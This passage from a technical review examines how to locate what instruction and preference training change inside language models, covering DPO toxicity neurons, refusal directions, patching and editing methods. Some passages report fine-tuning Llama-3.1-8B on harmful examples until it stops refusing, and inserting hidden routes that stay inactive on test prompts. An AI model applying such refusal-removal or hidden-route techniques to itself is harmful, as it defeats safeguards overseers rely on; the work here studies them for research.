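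Adding only the early change gives 1, because the base model's late stage can already use the signal. Adding only the late change gives 0, so a search that adds one stage at a time would identify only the early stage. The interaction equals the effect of removing a stage minus the effect of adding it, which is 1 − 0 = 1 for the late stage and 2 − 1 = 1 for the early stage.

Gemma shows this pattern in a real model. Adding trained weights only at the last token gave 53% accuracy, while removing them from an otherwise trained model brought accuracy close to zero. The last-token weights were therefore necessary, but they worked better when earlier tokens had trained weights too. The heads that Sun and colleagues found through activation patching also had much larger effects when removed than when added, which suggests they depend on changes elsewhere. In GPT-2 XL, removing the trained weights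 at the last token did less damage, so other positions could partly make up for them.

With more than two stages, the difference between the two designs is the sum of all the interactions that involve the chosen stage. This sum doesn't identify the other stages, and positive and negative interactions can cancel. Both designs can also miss a change entirely. Suppose training changes three stages, and any two of them are enough for the new behavior. Adding one changed stage to the base model has no effect, and neither does removing one from the trained model, because the other two remain. All three stages then look irrelevant, although together they account for the whole change in behavior.

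Finding such a case requires swapping several stages at once. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers, which is few enough to test, but the number grows quickly for larger groups and for single heads or neurons. The results from single swaps can narrow the choice. If removing a stage has a much larger effect than adding it, the experimenter can add it together with candidate stages before and after it until the missing effect appears. If adding it has the larger effect, the experimenter can remove it together with other stages to find which ones can take its place.

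## What the evidence shows about instruction and preference training

Preference training can make a language model much less toxic while barely changing its weights. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how this happens in GPT-2 medium and Llama-2-7B. They first trained a probe, a linear classifier, to distinguish toxic from harmless comments using the residual stream near the end of the model. The probe's weights define a direction that represents toxicity. They then picked the 128 MLP neurons whose output directions are most similar to this direction. Many of these neurons promote swear words or insults when active.

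Next they trained both models with DPO on pairs of continuations, one harmless and one toxic. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke extremely toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208 in GPT-2 and from 0.359 to 0.138 in Llama-2.

### Neurons that fire less because their input changed

How strongly a neuron fires depends on the dot product of its input weights and the stream. With input weights (2, 1) and a stream of (3, 1), the dot product is 7. If earlier layers shift the stream to (0, 1), the dot product falls to 1, even though the neuron's weights haven't changed.

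Lee and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2. The toxic neurons' weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their old values, but the stream reaching them had shifted in a consistent direction, and they fired less. In this report's terms, this drop in activity is an inherited change. The similarity alone doesn't quite prove this, because a vector can turn by 8 degrees and keep a similarity of 0.99, and when the stream vector is long, even a small turn in the weights can noticeably change the product of the two. A direct test would give the original neurons the DPO model's stream. If they then fired as little as the trained ones, the whole drop would be inherited.

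The shift in the stream came from many small local changes in earlier MLP layers. Most GPT-2 neurons have a slightly negative activation, such as around −0.1, when they are not active. If DPO changes such a neuron's output direction by −0.2 along some axis, the neuron adds −0.1 × −0.2 = 0.02 more along that axis. A thousand neurons that change this way move the stream by 20 along the axis. Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO spreads the change across so many neurons because its training objective penalizes departures from the original model.

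The same shift did not appear in Llama-2, where DPO lowered both the gate and the up value of the toxic neurons. The weights that compute these values had hardly changed either, so the cause probably also lies upstream, but the experiments did not trace it.

The toxic neurons can still produce toxic text after DPO. When the researchers multiplied the input weights of seven of them by ten in the DPO-trained GPT-2, its toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, slightly above the original model's 0.453. In Llama-2, forcing eight gates open restored 36% of the toxicity that DPO had removed. But scaling the same weights would probably make the original GPT-2 more toxic too, so the GPT-2 experiment doesn't measure how much of DPO's effect came from reducing these neurons' activation.

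### How much those neurons explain

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) measured that share by activation patching. They trained four models with DPO, then set the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their average activations after DPO. In a second experiment, they did the same for every neuron that pushed the stream less toward toxicity after DPO than before. The table gives toxicity scores, with the recovery in brackets. GPT-2's scores differ from those above because the study used a different toxicity classifier.

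| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Toxic neurons patched | All toxicity-reducing neurons patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 (0.24) | 0.139 (1.21) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 (0.03) | 0.278 (0.85) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 (0.02) | 0.260 (0.94) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 (0.16) | 0.138 (1.17) |

The toxic neurons therefore account for at most a quarter of the reduction, and for almost none of it in Llama and Gemma. An earlier version of the work, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, estimated their share at 31.8%. That estimate came from projecting activations onto a toxicity probe rather than from patching, so the two estimates measure slightly different things.

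After DPO, between 52% and 58% of all MLP neurons pushed the residual stream less toward toxicity, and the others pushed it more. Patching only the first group leaves out the neurons that offset part of the reduction, which is probably why recovery exceeds 1 in two models. The patch also holds each neuron at a constant value whatever the text, which freezes about 239,000 neurons in Llama. Setting the same neurons to their average activations from before DPO would show how much of the drop in toxicity comes from freezing them.

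Yang and colleagues divided the helpful neurons into four groups, by whether a neuron's output direction points toward or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. In Llama, the groups contribute about equally to the change along the toxicity direction, but patching them one after another recovered 3%, 9%, 29% and 44% of DPO's effect. The generated text's toxicity seems to change little until the residual stream has moved far enough. If the changes interact in this way, the effect credited to each group depends on the order of patching, and another order would probably have credited most of it to a different group.

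The two studies disagree about how important the toxic neurons are, but not about why they fire less. A shift that builds up over earlier layers can lower toxicity by reducing the toxic neurons' activations or by reaching the output directly through the residual stream. The low recovery from patching the toxic neurons suggests that most of the effect doesn't pass through them. One could test this by giving the DPO model's residual stream to the toxic neurons alone and then to everything except them.

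Neither study shows which layers' own weights matter most. Yang and colleagues copied activations, which combine changes made in a layer with changes inherited from earlier layers. They saw the largest reductions in late layers, but note that this may be partly because they took the toxicity direction from the last layer. Still, a change spread over half of all neurons fits poorly with Chaudhury's claim that preference training acts through a narrow band of middle layers.

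Both studies also trained on the same kind of artificial data. Lee and colleagues produced the toxic continuations by steering GPT-2 with their toxicity probe, so the training may have acted along the probe's direction more than ordinary preference training would. Yang and colleagues found that a single neuron in GPT-2 can raise one kind of toxicity and lower another, which makes their four groups less clear-cut.

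### When the text is represented well but the answer ignores it

The toxicity studies followed changes through layers and neurons. Laubrock, whose joined models were described earlier, also examined at which tokens a change acts. In the authorship task, the question and the cue "Answer:" (in German) come after the text, so information about the text reaches the answer through these later tokens.

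The models' internal states contained the information needed to tell human from AI textbook summaries, since probes on those states separated the two almost perfectly, with a median d′ of 3.70 (maximum 3.73). But OLMo 2's answers had a d′ of −0.12 before supervised fine-tuning and −0.50 after it, so fine-tuning made the model more likely to rank the texts in the wrong order.

Laubrock swapped the residual stream between these two checkpoints at 12 different layers, for one part of the prompt at a time. The table gives d′ on 238 summaries.

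| Positions exchanged | Base model with fine-tuned states | Fine-tuned model with base states |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.12 | −0.50 |
| The text, at any tested layer | −0.17 to −0.05 | −0.61 to −0.44 |
| Everything after the text, at layer 14 | −0.59 | −0.02 |

Laubrock concludes that fine-tuning changed OLMo 2's readout, the step where the model picks up information about the text and turns it into an answer. From layer 12 onward, the difference between the base and fine-tuned models moved with the states after the text. The fine-tuned model's text states did not make the base model's answers worse, and the base model's text states did not repair the fine-tuned model. Both should have happened if fine-tuning had spoiled what the model stores about the text.

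Probe results support the same conclusion. Across six model families, a probe trained at the text positions of one checkpoint worked almost as well on the other, with an average loss in d′ of at most 0.15. At the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms, the loss reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers.

A changed readout can evidently come from changes to weights in early layers. Combining the first 6 of OLMo 2's 32 layers from the fine-tuned model with the remaining layers from the base model reproduced the whole decline (−0.48). By mid-depth, though, the effect of those early weights appears at the tokens after the text.

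The negative result also does not fully rule out a role for the text states. When they are replaced at layer 14, the question's states already contain information from the recipient's own text states in the layers below. Replacing them at layer 2 avoids this, but those states contain only what the first two layers changed. Laubrock notes that exchanging the text states at all layers up to a given depth at once would help separate the possibilities, but did not run that test. In OLMo 2, the instruction before the text also carried some of the difference below layer 12.

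In Apertus, the other model, the text states did matter. Replacing the base model's text states with fine-tuned ones at layers 2 to 12 removed 22% to 46% of the difference between the two checkpoints. Replacing them at layer 14 or later had no effect.

Apertus also illustrates Laubrock's warning that hybrids can produce effects of their own. The base model scored 0.43 and the fine-tuned model −0.04, but the base model scored −0.48 when given the fine-tuned model's states after the text at layer 12. That is a recovery of 1.9, even though neither original model makes that judgment. Of the hybrids that joined early and late layers, 6 of 18 for Apertus and 4 of 18 for OLMo 2 scored reliably outside the range of the two originals. According to Laubrock, joining layers shows which weights are enough to carry a difference into another model, but not that those layers compute it.

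### A repair that did change the representation

Fine-tuning improved the same models' judgments of negated statements. In OLMo 2, d′ rose from 0.34 to 3.09 on 100 pairs of statements. The table shows how much of this gain the base model got from fine-tuned states at different positions.

| Layer | States of the statement | States after the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
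| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |

The fine-tuned model's layer-12 states for the statement produced most of the repair, even though the base model computed every later layer. Fine-tuning had improved how OLMo 2 represents the statement, and the base model's readout could already use the improved representation. By layer 16, the improvement had moved to the tokens after the statement.

When the statement came before the question, the statement's states still transferred 75% of the gain at layer 12, so the gain did not come merely from the fine-tuned model reading the statement with the question in mind. In Apertus, the statement's states never transferred more than 23%, while the states after the statement transferred 96% at layer 10. The same kind of training therefore repaired the same judgment mostly through the representation in the first model and mostly through the readout in Apertus.

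### Teaching a model the wrong readout

Laubrock also tested whether training data can set the readout directly. All versions of an OLMo 2 base model were trained on the same 20,000 conversations, and some were also trained on 1,994 authorship judgments of German news texts, with either correct or random labels. The table gives the resulting d′.

| Test texts | No authorship judgments | Correct labels | Random labels |
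|---|---|---|---|
| New texts of the same kind | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Local newspaper articles | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Short chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Training on correct labels improved the models' judgments of three kinds of text but made their judgments of chat messages worse than chance. A probe trained on each model's own states still separated human from AI messages about as well as before, with a d′ of 1.32 after this training and 1.42 in the base model, so the models had kept the information about the chats.

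A probe trained to recognize AI-written news in the base model tended to rank chats the wrong way round, scoring human-written ones as more likely to be AI-written. From message to message, the answers of the models trained on correct labels correlated with the probe's scores (0.68), while those of the models trained on random labels did not (0.04). Training had evidently taught the models to use signs of AI authorship that are valid for news but misleading for chats.

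This is stronger evidence for a changed readout than the patches alone, because the experiment controlled what the models learned. But it does not explain the original decline in OLMo 2. Fine-tuning on the 20,000 ordinary conversations left the score for textbook summaries at −0.12, while the official fine-tuning, on about 940,000 conversations, had lowered it to −0.50.

### What carries over from the base model

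In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for parts of a model that survive instruction and preference training. They compared factual knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence before and after training, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

To study factual knowledge, the researchers took pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied the model's state at one token and one layer from the true statement into the false one, and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" toward "TRUE". Repeating this for every token and layer gave a map of which places affect the answer. The maps for Llama's base and instruction-tuned versions had correlations of 0.98 to 0.998 on seven datasets. Before comparing the maps, however, they rescaled each one and set everything in the lower half of its range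 to zero, which hides small differences and any overall change in strength. As with the 72 heads in the box task, places that affect the answer in both models could still compute different things in each.

Patches between the two models are more informative. States from the base model almost always worked in the trained one, but states from the trained model often failed in the base one. Du and colleagues conclude that training kept the old representations of facts and added new ones. If so, the trained model's later layers could use both kinds, while the base model's could use only the old kind. The base model may also fail more often because it responds more weakly, since Laubrock found that base models generally give much less extreme probabilities than trained ones.

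Du and colleagues looked for one direction in the model's internal state for truthfulness and another for refusal. They found the truthfulness direction by subtracting the average state for false statements from the average for true ones. They then tested whether shifting states along each direction changed the model's behavior. The truthfulness directions were similar before and after training, and the direction from either model worked in the other. The refusal directions differed, and the base model's had limited effect in the trained model, although the trained model's worked in the base model.

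The base model can therefore already turn a suitable signal into a refusal. Training may have caused earlier layers to produce that signal for harmful requests, while later layers could already respond to it. An artificial shift doesn't prove this, because a large enough shift can change a model's behavior through a mechanism that training never used. The failure in the other direction suggests that training also changed which signal the model responds to.

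To study confidence, Du and colleagues examined entropy neurons, which have large weights but hardly favor any particular token. These neurons act through the final rescaling step to make the whole set of predictions more or less certain. Largely the same neurons played this role before and after training, so the researchers conclude that entropy neurons do not explain why trained models differ in confidence. But this overlap is not enough to support that conclusion, because the same neurons can fire differently after training. The toxic neurons in GPT-2, for example, were the same before and after DPO but fired less because their input had changed. Ruling out entropy neurons would require copying their activations from the trained model into the base model and checking whether its confidence changes.

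### Instructions as a signal for later layers

In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) studied how OLMo 2 represents an instruction before the prompt names what the instruction applies to. They compared the base model with the checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO. One instruction was to say whether an animal can fly, and another was to give the animal's typical color. The researchers copied the state at the last token of the instruction into a second prompt, which had no instruction, only a filler token followed by the animal's name. The copied state replaced the state at the filler token. If the right answer then moved up the model's ranking of next tokens, the copied state carried the instruction. They call such states instruction vectors.

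Copying the vectors from two layers together usually helped more than the sum of the gains from copying each layer's vectors alone, in both the base model and the trained ones. For the question about flying, copying the vectors from layers 3 and 7 worked well together but much less well separately.

Part of this interaction may come from the measure, which was one divided by the answer's rank. If each vector alone moved the answer from rank 100 to rank 10, and both together moved it to rank 1, each vector would divide the rank by ten. But each alone would raise the measure by only 0.09, from 0.01 to 0.10, while both together would raise it by 0.99. The researchers saw a similar pattern in the answer's logit, which doesn't have this problem, although an unusually large vector can raise the logits of all tokens at once.

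Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue that training did not create the instruction vectors, because the base model forms them too. In a further analysis that does not rely on patching, they found that the vectors select which computation the later layers perform, and that this selection depends on instruction tuning. That would mean the important change is in how the later layers use an instruction the model could already represent.

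Two earlier results would be unexpected if the base model's instruction vectors were as good as the trained model's. Zhou's trained late layers had more effect after trained early layers than after base ones, and Sun and colleagues found early neurons whose own weights help a model obey format instructions. Vectors that look alike in a patching test may still differ in ways that affect trained late layers. The tasks also differ, because answering "yes" or "no" about an animal is less demanding than opening a helpful reply or writing a whole answer in capital letters. Using the base model's instruction vectors in the trained model would show whether training improved them.

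### Knowing the training phase does not reveal the stage

When developers release a checkpoint after each training phase, it is easy to find out which phase changed a behavior, but this does not help find where in the model's computation the change occurred.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a dissertation unrelated to the toxicity study, compares base models with their aligned versions by branching factor, which is roughly the number of next tokens a model treats as realistic options. It is 4 when four tokens are equally likely and close to 1 when one is almost certain. Aligned models generally have lower branching factors, so their answers vary less. For OLMo 2, Yang used the DPO checkpoint as the aligned model, so the comparison covers both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Measuring the checkpoint between these two phases would show how much each contributed.

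Even if we know that DPO lowered the branching factor, the cause could be anywhere in the model. Suppose a base model chooses between two tokens with logits of 1 and 0. Their probabilities are 73% and 27%, for a branching factor of 1.79. Training might triple a signal in an early layer and leave the later layers, which pass it on, unchanged. Or it might triple the scale of the output step. Both changes produce logits of 3 and 0 and lower the branching factor to 1.21, so no measurement of the outputs could distinguish them.

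The branching factor also falls as a model writes, without further training. When Yang replaced the start of a model's answer with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again in both base and aligned models as they continued writing. Some of the narrowing therefore comes from a model conditioning on its own text, and anyone comparing checkpoints has to separate this from the effect of training.

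A model may learn a behavior in an earlier or later phase than the one in which the behavior appears. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions from OLMo 3 and Tulu 3. After supervised fine-tuning, a model's answers to the same question were already very similar, and DPO and reinforcement learning made them only slightly more so. That seems to point to supervised fine-tuning as the cause.

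Fortier and colleagues then fine-tuned a Llama-3.1-8B base model themselves. One of their training examples compared time to a sandwich. When asked for a metaphor about time, the model still compared it to a river in 48% of its answers, and changing that took five to seven copies of the sandwich example. Base models gave similarly repetitive answers under some prompts. The researchers conclude that supervised fine-tuning mostly reveals preferences from pretraining, though they tested the effect of the training data on only five metaphor topics.

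OLMo 2 is the clearest case of one training phase changing a model's computation in several places. Supervised fine-tuning made its authorship judgments of textbook summaries worse and its judgments of negated statements better, and later phases changed both much less. Laubrock compared the same two checkpoints on both tasks. The first 6 fine-tuned layers were enough to make the authorship judgments worse, and patching detected no contribution from the text states. For negation, replacing the first 8 fine-tuned layers with the base model's did not reduce the improvement, most of which appeared in the statement's states at layer 12.

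## How far the methods can be trusted

In the studies of instruction and preference training, researchers couldn't check the answers because nobody knew in advance which stages training had changed. Researchers can create a case with a known answer by training only certain layers and freezing the rest. A method that works should then identify only the trained layers as changed.

### Training that can change only one layer

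*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes experiments of this kind. In each run, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train only a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to the residual stream at one layer's output. They trained one vector at a time because vectors at several layers interact, which makes it hard to tell which one caused an improvement.

Training can often teach the same behavior at many layers. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026), a single fixed vector recovered most of the gain from reinforcement learning when placed at low or middle layers, but much less when placed near the output. Panigrahi and colleagues' results with biases showed that ordinary training doesn't necessarily put a behavior where it is easy to teach.

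The effect of a change in one layer can also depend on layers that training did not change. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) gives an example from Ouro-1.4B, a model that passes its input through the same layers several times. After four passes, the unmodified model could handle problems of about 2.5 lines. A LoRA correction at layer 6, active only in the last pass, raised this to 21.6 lines. A correction at layer 20 taught the model the answer format but left it at 2.6 lines. The improvement evidently requires the frozen middle layers to process the corrected state. Disabling those layers would probably remove the improvement, so an experimenter could mistake them for the layers that changed.

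Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that studied toxicity, came closest to testing a localization method in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, on harmful examples until it almost never refused harmful requests. In some runs they froze the lower layers. They then copied the original model's complete state into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time and at every generated token. The table shows the first tested layer where copying restored at least half of the possible refusals.

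| Frozen layers | First layer that training could change | Layer where half of the refusals returned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15 |
| 0 to 5 | 6 | 15 |
| 0 to 17 | 18 | 27 or 28 |
| 0 to 23 | 24 | 29 or 30 |
| 0 to 27 | 28 | 30 or later |

The method never identified a frozen layer as changed, and it could not have, because the two models' states are identical there. But the halfway point is a poor estimate of where the changes begin. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, copying the state at layers 18, 21 or 24 restored hardly any refusals, so taking the halfway point as the first changed layer would be wrong by nine or ten layers. In five other models, the halfway point was two to nine layers above the last frozen layer.

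The test is also partial because we know which layers training could change, but not which of those changes mattered. The late halfway point may therefore correctly reflect the layers that matter most.

### Frozen parts whose output changes

A method that reports a local change in a frozen component is wrong, even if the component's output changed. *SceneMiner* (Aburaddaha, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports such a change in output in a model that analyzes driving scenes from camera images. Separate parts of the model tag the scene, estimate its risk and predict motion. When the researchers replaced the motion part with a stronger one, the new part's output changed a stream that the other parts also use. A measure of tagging accuracy fell by about a third, and the correlation between the estimated risk and its target changed sign, although the weights of the tagging and risk parts stayed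 identical to the last bit.

Comparing outputs before and after training would flag both frozen parts as changed, but running them on their old inputs would show that they had not changed. The researchers fixed the problem by freezing everything that feeds the shared stream and setting up each new module to have no effect at first. The tagging and risk scores then stayed within 0.0001 of their old values.

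In *What Should We Freeze?*, Aguilar (2026) cut the connections from trainable neurons into frozen ones in a small image classifier, so that changed inputs couldn't reach the frozen part. With 70% of the neurons frozen, this increased the advantage of a carefully chosen frozen set over a random one by 54 points. The score runs to 100 points and combines accuracy on the old and new tasks.

A transformer can't be cut in the same way because its layers share a residual stream. Aguilar froze every attention weight in Qwen3-1.7B and taught the model 150 invented facts. Accuracy on the worst of three old tasks still fell from 58% to 36%, compared with a fall to 26% after full fine-tuning. These figures don't show how much of the drop came from the new MLP weights themselves and how much from the changed inputs to the frozen attention.

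### A comparison that is still missing

No published study appears to have scored several localization methods on models whose trained layers are known. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) instead scores methods on ten models with known trained behaviors, counting a success when a method finds a latent that reflects the training and can steer the model. Its new crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, while three earlier versions succeeded on four to six. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) cites earlier tests on compiled transformers, whose weights researchers generate from a program so that the purpose of each step is clear. Those tests check whether a method finds a mechanism, but not whether it finds what training changed.

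The missing experiment would be simple to run. Take a 32-layer model, train a correction in the MLP of layer 12 and freeze everything else. The correct results would be:

| Method | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Subtracting the weights | A change only in layer 12 |
| Comparing activations | No difference until layer 12, then differences of any size |
| Copying complete states into the base model | Recovery of 0 through layer 11 and 1 from layer 12 onward |
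| Running a later head's base weights on the trained model's stream | The same output as the trained head |
| Joining early and late layers | The whole effect in the half that contains layer 12, and no interaction |
| Copying the weights of one layer, in either direction | The whole effect for layer 12 and none for any other layer |

If one of these exact methods gave a different result, the cause would be a bug. The experiment would be a more informative test of shortcuts such as gradient estimates, partial patches and learned dictionaries, which can fail even without bugs.

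Two variations would make this test harder. In one, the experimenter also trains layer 5 on unrelated text, so that its weights change without affecting the behavior of interest. A good method should distinguish this change from the one in layer 12. In the other, layers 12 and 20 learn the behavior together. If their changes interact, there is no single correct way to divide the effect between them, but a method should still identify both layers and predict what happens when the experimenter copies both.

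In a very small model, an experimenter could test every combination of base and trained weights, component by component. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last letter of a string, then to refuse one of these tasks. Patching suggested that refusal runs through the components that had done the original copying. Those patches moved activations between prompts in the fine-tuned model, so they don't locate the changed weights. But these models have only two attention parts and two MLPs, which gives 16 combinations to test, leaving aside the embeddings and output step.

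Another option is to make the change deliberately. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited the weights of Gemma 2 2B to replace single facts, for example to put the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They then compared maps of the features that contribute to the answer before and after the edit. On average, 94% of the features in the new map counted as newly active, but only 14% had changed by more than features typically did on control prompts about other subjects.

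The feature dictionary, which came from the unedited model, also described the edited model poorly on exactly the prompts the edit affected. A dictionary can also create differences, as crosscoders with an L1 penalty do. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a toy model with known shared and exclusive factors. It showed a difference between shared and exclusive features that researchers had seen in real models with 1,024 latents for 700 factors, but not with 4,096 latents for 450.

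### Where a behavior is and where an edit works

For facts, intervening at a location and seeing whether the behavior changes is a poor way to confirm that location. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that the 28-layer model GPT-J completes correctly. They added noise to the tokens that name the subject, which made the model lose the fact. They then restored the original outputs of a few MLP layers at a time and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. Separately, they tried to replace each fact with a false one by editing a single MLP matrix, repeating this at nine different layers.

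At layer 6, where such edits are usually made, they worked slightly less well for facts that the restoration test located there (a correlation of −0.13). Across all nine layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the restoration results raised this only to 94.8%.

These percentages exaggerate the contrast. Edits scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from failures at that one layer, leaving little for anything else to explain. But Hase and colleagues got the same general result with other localization methods, editing methods, models and measures of success. Even when they designed the editing task to match the restoration test, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the test to choose a layer.

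Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem when studying truthfulness. In Alpaca-7B, they picked the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose outputs best distinguished true from false answers. Adding a simple shift to these heads made the model more truthful, while shifting 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looks like strong evidence that truthfulness is localized in the chosen heads.

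When Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set, the difference disappeared, and random heads worked about as well as the chosen ones. Both came close to fine-tuning the output matrices of all heads. Wang and Veitch also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five were each enough on their own. None of the five had stood out in the original search.

An edit optimized to produce a behavior is weak evidence of where in the model the behavior was located before the edit. Copying weights from a trained model is a stricter test, because the experimenter can't tune the copied values. Panigrahi and colleagues' grafts are between the two in strictness, because their values came from the trained model but a search chose which ones to copy.

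Locating a behavior doesn't guarantee that one can protect it there. Lee and colleagues froze the layers up to the point where refusals returned. They found that this helped when only a few harmful examples had entered the data by accident, but training on many such examples still removed refusals through other layers.

More encouragingly, in *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), training only the located components gave better accuracy than unrestricted training on several tasks. But as with Li and colleagues' freezing experiment, only a comparison with an equal number of randomly chosen components would show whether the location mattered.

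### States that the receiving model never produces

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that patched states often fall outside the range a model normally produces. This is harmless if the unusual part doesn't affect later layers. But it can activate pathways the model never uses on ordinary text, and the patch may then produce the expected answer through the wrong mechanism.

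*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, checks how unusual a patched state is by computing its Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the state is from the average in units of normal variation. It flags distances above 2, but that threshold is far too low in high dimensions, because the typical distance of an ordinary state is about the square root of its number of dimensions, or 64 for a state with 4,096. Unless the library corrects for this, it would flag nearly every state.

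Even a well-calibrated distance may not help detect patches that work through a hidden route. Liu and Chen added hidden routes to four language models, designed to stay inactive on all test prompts. They switched these routes off to find exactly which successful patches had depended on them. They then scored each method of detecting those patches from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Two distances used in earlier work scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a task about gendered pronouns and never above 0.62 on any task. Patches that worked through a hidden route were often closer to normal states than those that worked properly.

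Liu and Chen instead propose a check on later neurons. It keeps each one within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. The check scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden route pushed single neurons out of their normal range. When each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A version that also accounts for combinations did better in some cases, but scored only 0.48 for Qwen2.5-7B on the pronoun task.

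In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was about 30% on one grammar task when patches could not use the directions normally involved. Each patch moved states between prompts within one model, so the rates may differ for hybrids of two models.

### When part of a state does more than it should

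Copying only some directions of a state has a problem of its own. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with a tiny network that turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The output always equals x. The first value varies but has no effect. The second would have an effect but is always zero.

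The network's state is (1, 0, 1) when it runs on 1 and (5, 0, 5) when it runs on 5. Copying from the second run into the first along the diagonal between the first two values spreads the difference in the first value equally over both. The state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This exactly matches the output for 5, but the patch works through the second value, which the network never uses. The third value, which carries the signal, does not change.

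Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small by training one to change which name the model chose. It was in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the task. They also showed that editing a fact can activate a dormant pathway in the same way, which may be why Hase and colleagues' edits worked at layers that did not seem to store the fact.

To detect the problem, Makelov and colleagues remove the part of the direction that the next weight matrix maps to zero and check whether the effect remains. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test also rejects correct directions. In the tiny network, copying along the third value is correct, but only 20% of its effect remains. By the same calculation, the misleading diagonal keeps 40%, so it does better on the test. According to Wu and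 colleagues, the original code also rescales the remaining direction to length 1. With that step, both directions keep their full effect, so the test still can't identify the real route in this example.

Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak, because the trained directions in MLP layers produced the intended name in at most 4.2% of cases. They regard dormant routes as facts about the network, not illusions. That view is reasonable for studying what a network can do, but for locating what training changed, it matters whether the model uses a route on ordinary text.

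If copying part of a state has a larger effect than copying all of it, that is a warning sign. Suppose that one part of the difference between two states raises a score by 6 and the rest lowers it by 2. Copying only the first part then raises the score by 6, while copying everything raises it by 4. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that, for small differences, a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. On one benchmark, trained directions scored two to three times as high as the whole state. In their own experiments, most of the excess disappeared when they trained the directions to match a target effect rather than to make the effect as large as possible. They recommend reporting the whole-state effect for comparison. Todd and colleagues' patches pass this check, since none did better than the fine-tuned model.

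### Later layers that compensate

Restoring one stage's old weights can reduce a behavior by less than that stage contributes, because later layers can compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that disabling one attention layer often makes another compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that the effect occurs in several models but is imperfect and noisy.

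Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that components that seem to switch on as backups when another component is disabled were already active and counteracting it. Suppose a neuron adds 5 to a score and a later one subtracts 40% of that, for a net gain of 3. Disabling the first neuron also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5.

To test this, Ahmad and colleagues changed a key neuron's signal in several steps, from full strength through zero to fully reversed, while four models judged statements true or false. Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. A backup that switches on only after a failure would have responded with a sudden jump. The results cover one kind of task, plus a smaller test on GPT-2 small.

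For training changes, the experimenter could add a quarter, half and three quarters of the weight change and plot the result. Whether compensation is a problem depends on the question. The loss of 3 is the right number for predicting the effect of restoring the old weights, but it is smaller than the neuron's direct contribution.

### The measure and the text

Suppose training changes two layers, each of which raises the logit difference between the right and wrong answers by 4, starting from 0. The probability of the right answer goes from 50% to 98.2% and then to 99.97%. Measuring by probability gives the first layer 96% of the credit. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, which gives each layer half. They also found that the middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL looked two to five times as important when they damaged the prompt with random noise as when they swapped in another subject.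 Cross-model patching avoids the choice of how to damage the prompt because both models receive the same intact prompt.

Scoring complete answers raises a similar problem. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 answers to harmful prompts both by looking for refusal phrases and by asking another model whether each answer was unsafe. The two methods gave conflicting results for 9,653 answers, mostly because the answer was safe but contained no refusal phrase. Freezing the lower layers reduced the number of unsafe answers but hardly raised the number of refusals.

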